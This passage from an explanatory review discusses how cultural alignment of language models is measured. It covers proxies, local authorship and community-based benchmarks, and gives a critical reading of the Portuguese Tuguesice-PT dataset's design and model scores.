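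This reply shows that studies don't need to share one definition of culture, but researchers still have to specify what their proxy should predict. Blood pressure is a good proxy for heart attack risk because researchers followed patients for years and found that those with high readings had more heart attacks. They could do this because they knew what a heart attack was. Researchers can't check in the same way whether answers about abortion stand for a culture until they specify which other behaviour those answers should predict. Different studies can use different behaviours, such as how people treat elderly relatives.

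Studies that make no claim about culture, such as Santurkar and colleagues', need no target at all.

### Naming the proxy and asking local people

The easiest remedy is to name the proxy. For example, "GPT-4o is culturally closest to Finland" becomes "GPT-4o's answers to ten survey questions in English were closest to the Finnish average", which is clearly not a claim about manners. Bagheri Nezhad would also have every report state whether the questions were written by local people or translated, which varieties of the language they use, which minorities are missing, and who checked the results. Disclosure alone has limits, since many of the 57 papers acknowledge the weakness of their proxy and use it anyway.

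Zhou and colleagues suggest a more modest goal, which they call localisation. Software companies adapt programs to particular markets without claiming to understand the cultures there, and developers of language models could likewise specify the users and the task. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, users' medical knowledge may matter more than their nationality. Bruinsma and colleagues' Swedish study comes close to this approach in politics. It supports conclusions about writing assistance in one election without relying on a theory of Swedish culture.

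Local authorship means that people from a place write the questions themselves. Bagheri Nezhad cites DaKultur, a Danish project which found that automatically translated data were inadequate for judging a model's awareness of Danish culture, while data from native speakers made the evaluation more useful. In community-based evaluation, local people also help decide what to test. HESEIA, for example, is a dataset on social bias developed in Latin American schools. Such collaboration changes which stereotypes and everyday situations a test includes, a choice that outsiders would otherwise make without noticing.

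It is hard to decide who speaks for a community. Bagheri Nezhad warns that communities disagree internally and that their norms change, and cites an audit of 105 benchmarks, which together focus mostly on majority populations and dominant languages. A panel of local experts could reproduce that imbalance within one country. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to record disagreement and accept several correct answers. They also want social scientists to help lead projects from the start. This approach suits political questions, which usually have no single correct answer, but it makes models harder to rank and costs far more than downloading a survey.

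### A Portuguese test that doesn't mention Portugal

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, tried to build a dataset that distinguishes models adapted to a culture from those that aren't. They object that many existing tests ask for tourist clichés or encyclopaedia facts, and that naming the country in the question gives the model a hint that real users seldom provide. They also reject surveys as a measure of culture, because what a group regards as its own often has little to do with class or education, just as Portuguese people of every level of education enjoy fado music.

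Nine students aged 19 to 25 wrote questions for the Tuguesice-PT dataset, and a separate team checked them. Under the guidelines, questions should be short and factual, with one correct answer that anybody who grew up and went to school in Portugal should know. The answer should be different in Brazil and other Portuguese-speaking countries, and the question shouldn't mention Portugal. One example is in what year the republican revolution took place. The final set has 327 questions.

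For comparison, the team also made a Portuguese version of BLEnD, a widely used benchmark of everyday knowledge whose questions usually name the country. They tested each model twice, first with the question alone and then with an instruction to assume a Portuguese cultural context. Gervásio is a version of Meta's Llama with extra training on European Portuguese, which makes Llama a natural comparison. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

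| Model | Tuguesice-PT, question alone | Tuguesice-PT, with instruction | BLEnD-PT, question alone | BLEnD-PT, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3 | 38.5 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| Llama 8B | 9.8 | 40.4 | 40.5 | 44.0 |

When given only the question, the larger Gervásio beats the larger Llama by 14 points on the new test and by less than 2 on BLEnD-PT. Branco and colleagues conclude that their design better distinguishes specialised models from general ones. This is convincing for the large pair, but the small pair differs by only 1.5 points on the new test, or five questions out of 327, which could easily be chance.

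When the prompt says that the questions are about Portugal, both Llama models score slightly higher than their Portuguese counterparts, and Gemini scores far higher than all of them. The extra training made the large Gervásio model more likely to treat a question in Portuguese as coming from Portugal, but it doesn't seem to have given Gervásio more knowledge of the country. The test seems to measure this tendency to assume Portugal, which is useful for a chatbot in Lisbon. BLEnD-PT can't detect it because its questions already indicate the country. But the tendency is narrower than cultural alignment, and a single sentence in the prompt largely replaces it.

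The low scores are also partly a result of the design. Under one guideline, ChatGPT and similar models should ideally get the question wrong. Questions chosen this way will be difficult for such models whether or not they capture anything central to Portuguese life. Branco and colleagues report no scores for Portuguese people, so it isn't known whether most adults in Portugal could answer the questions that the models got wrong.

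The guidelines also deliberately leave culture undefined and let the students decide what counts. This keeps an outsider's idea of Portugal out of the dataset, but it makes the judgement of nine young people, as filtered by the checking team, the working definition. Many of the published examples concern dates in political history, such as that of the first elections after the dictatorship, and a different group, such as retired fishermen, might have asked about other things.
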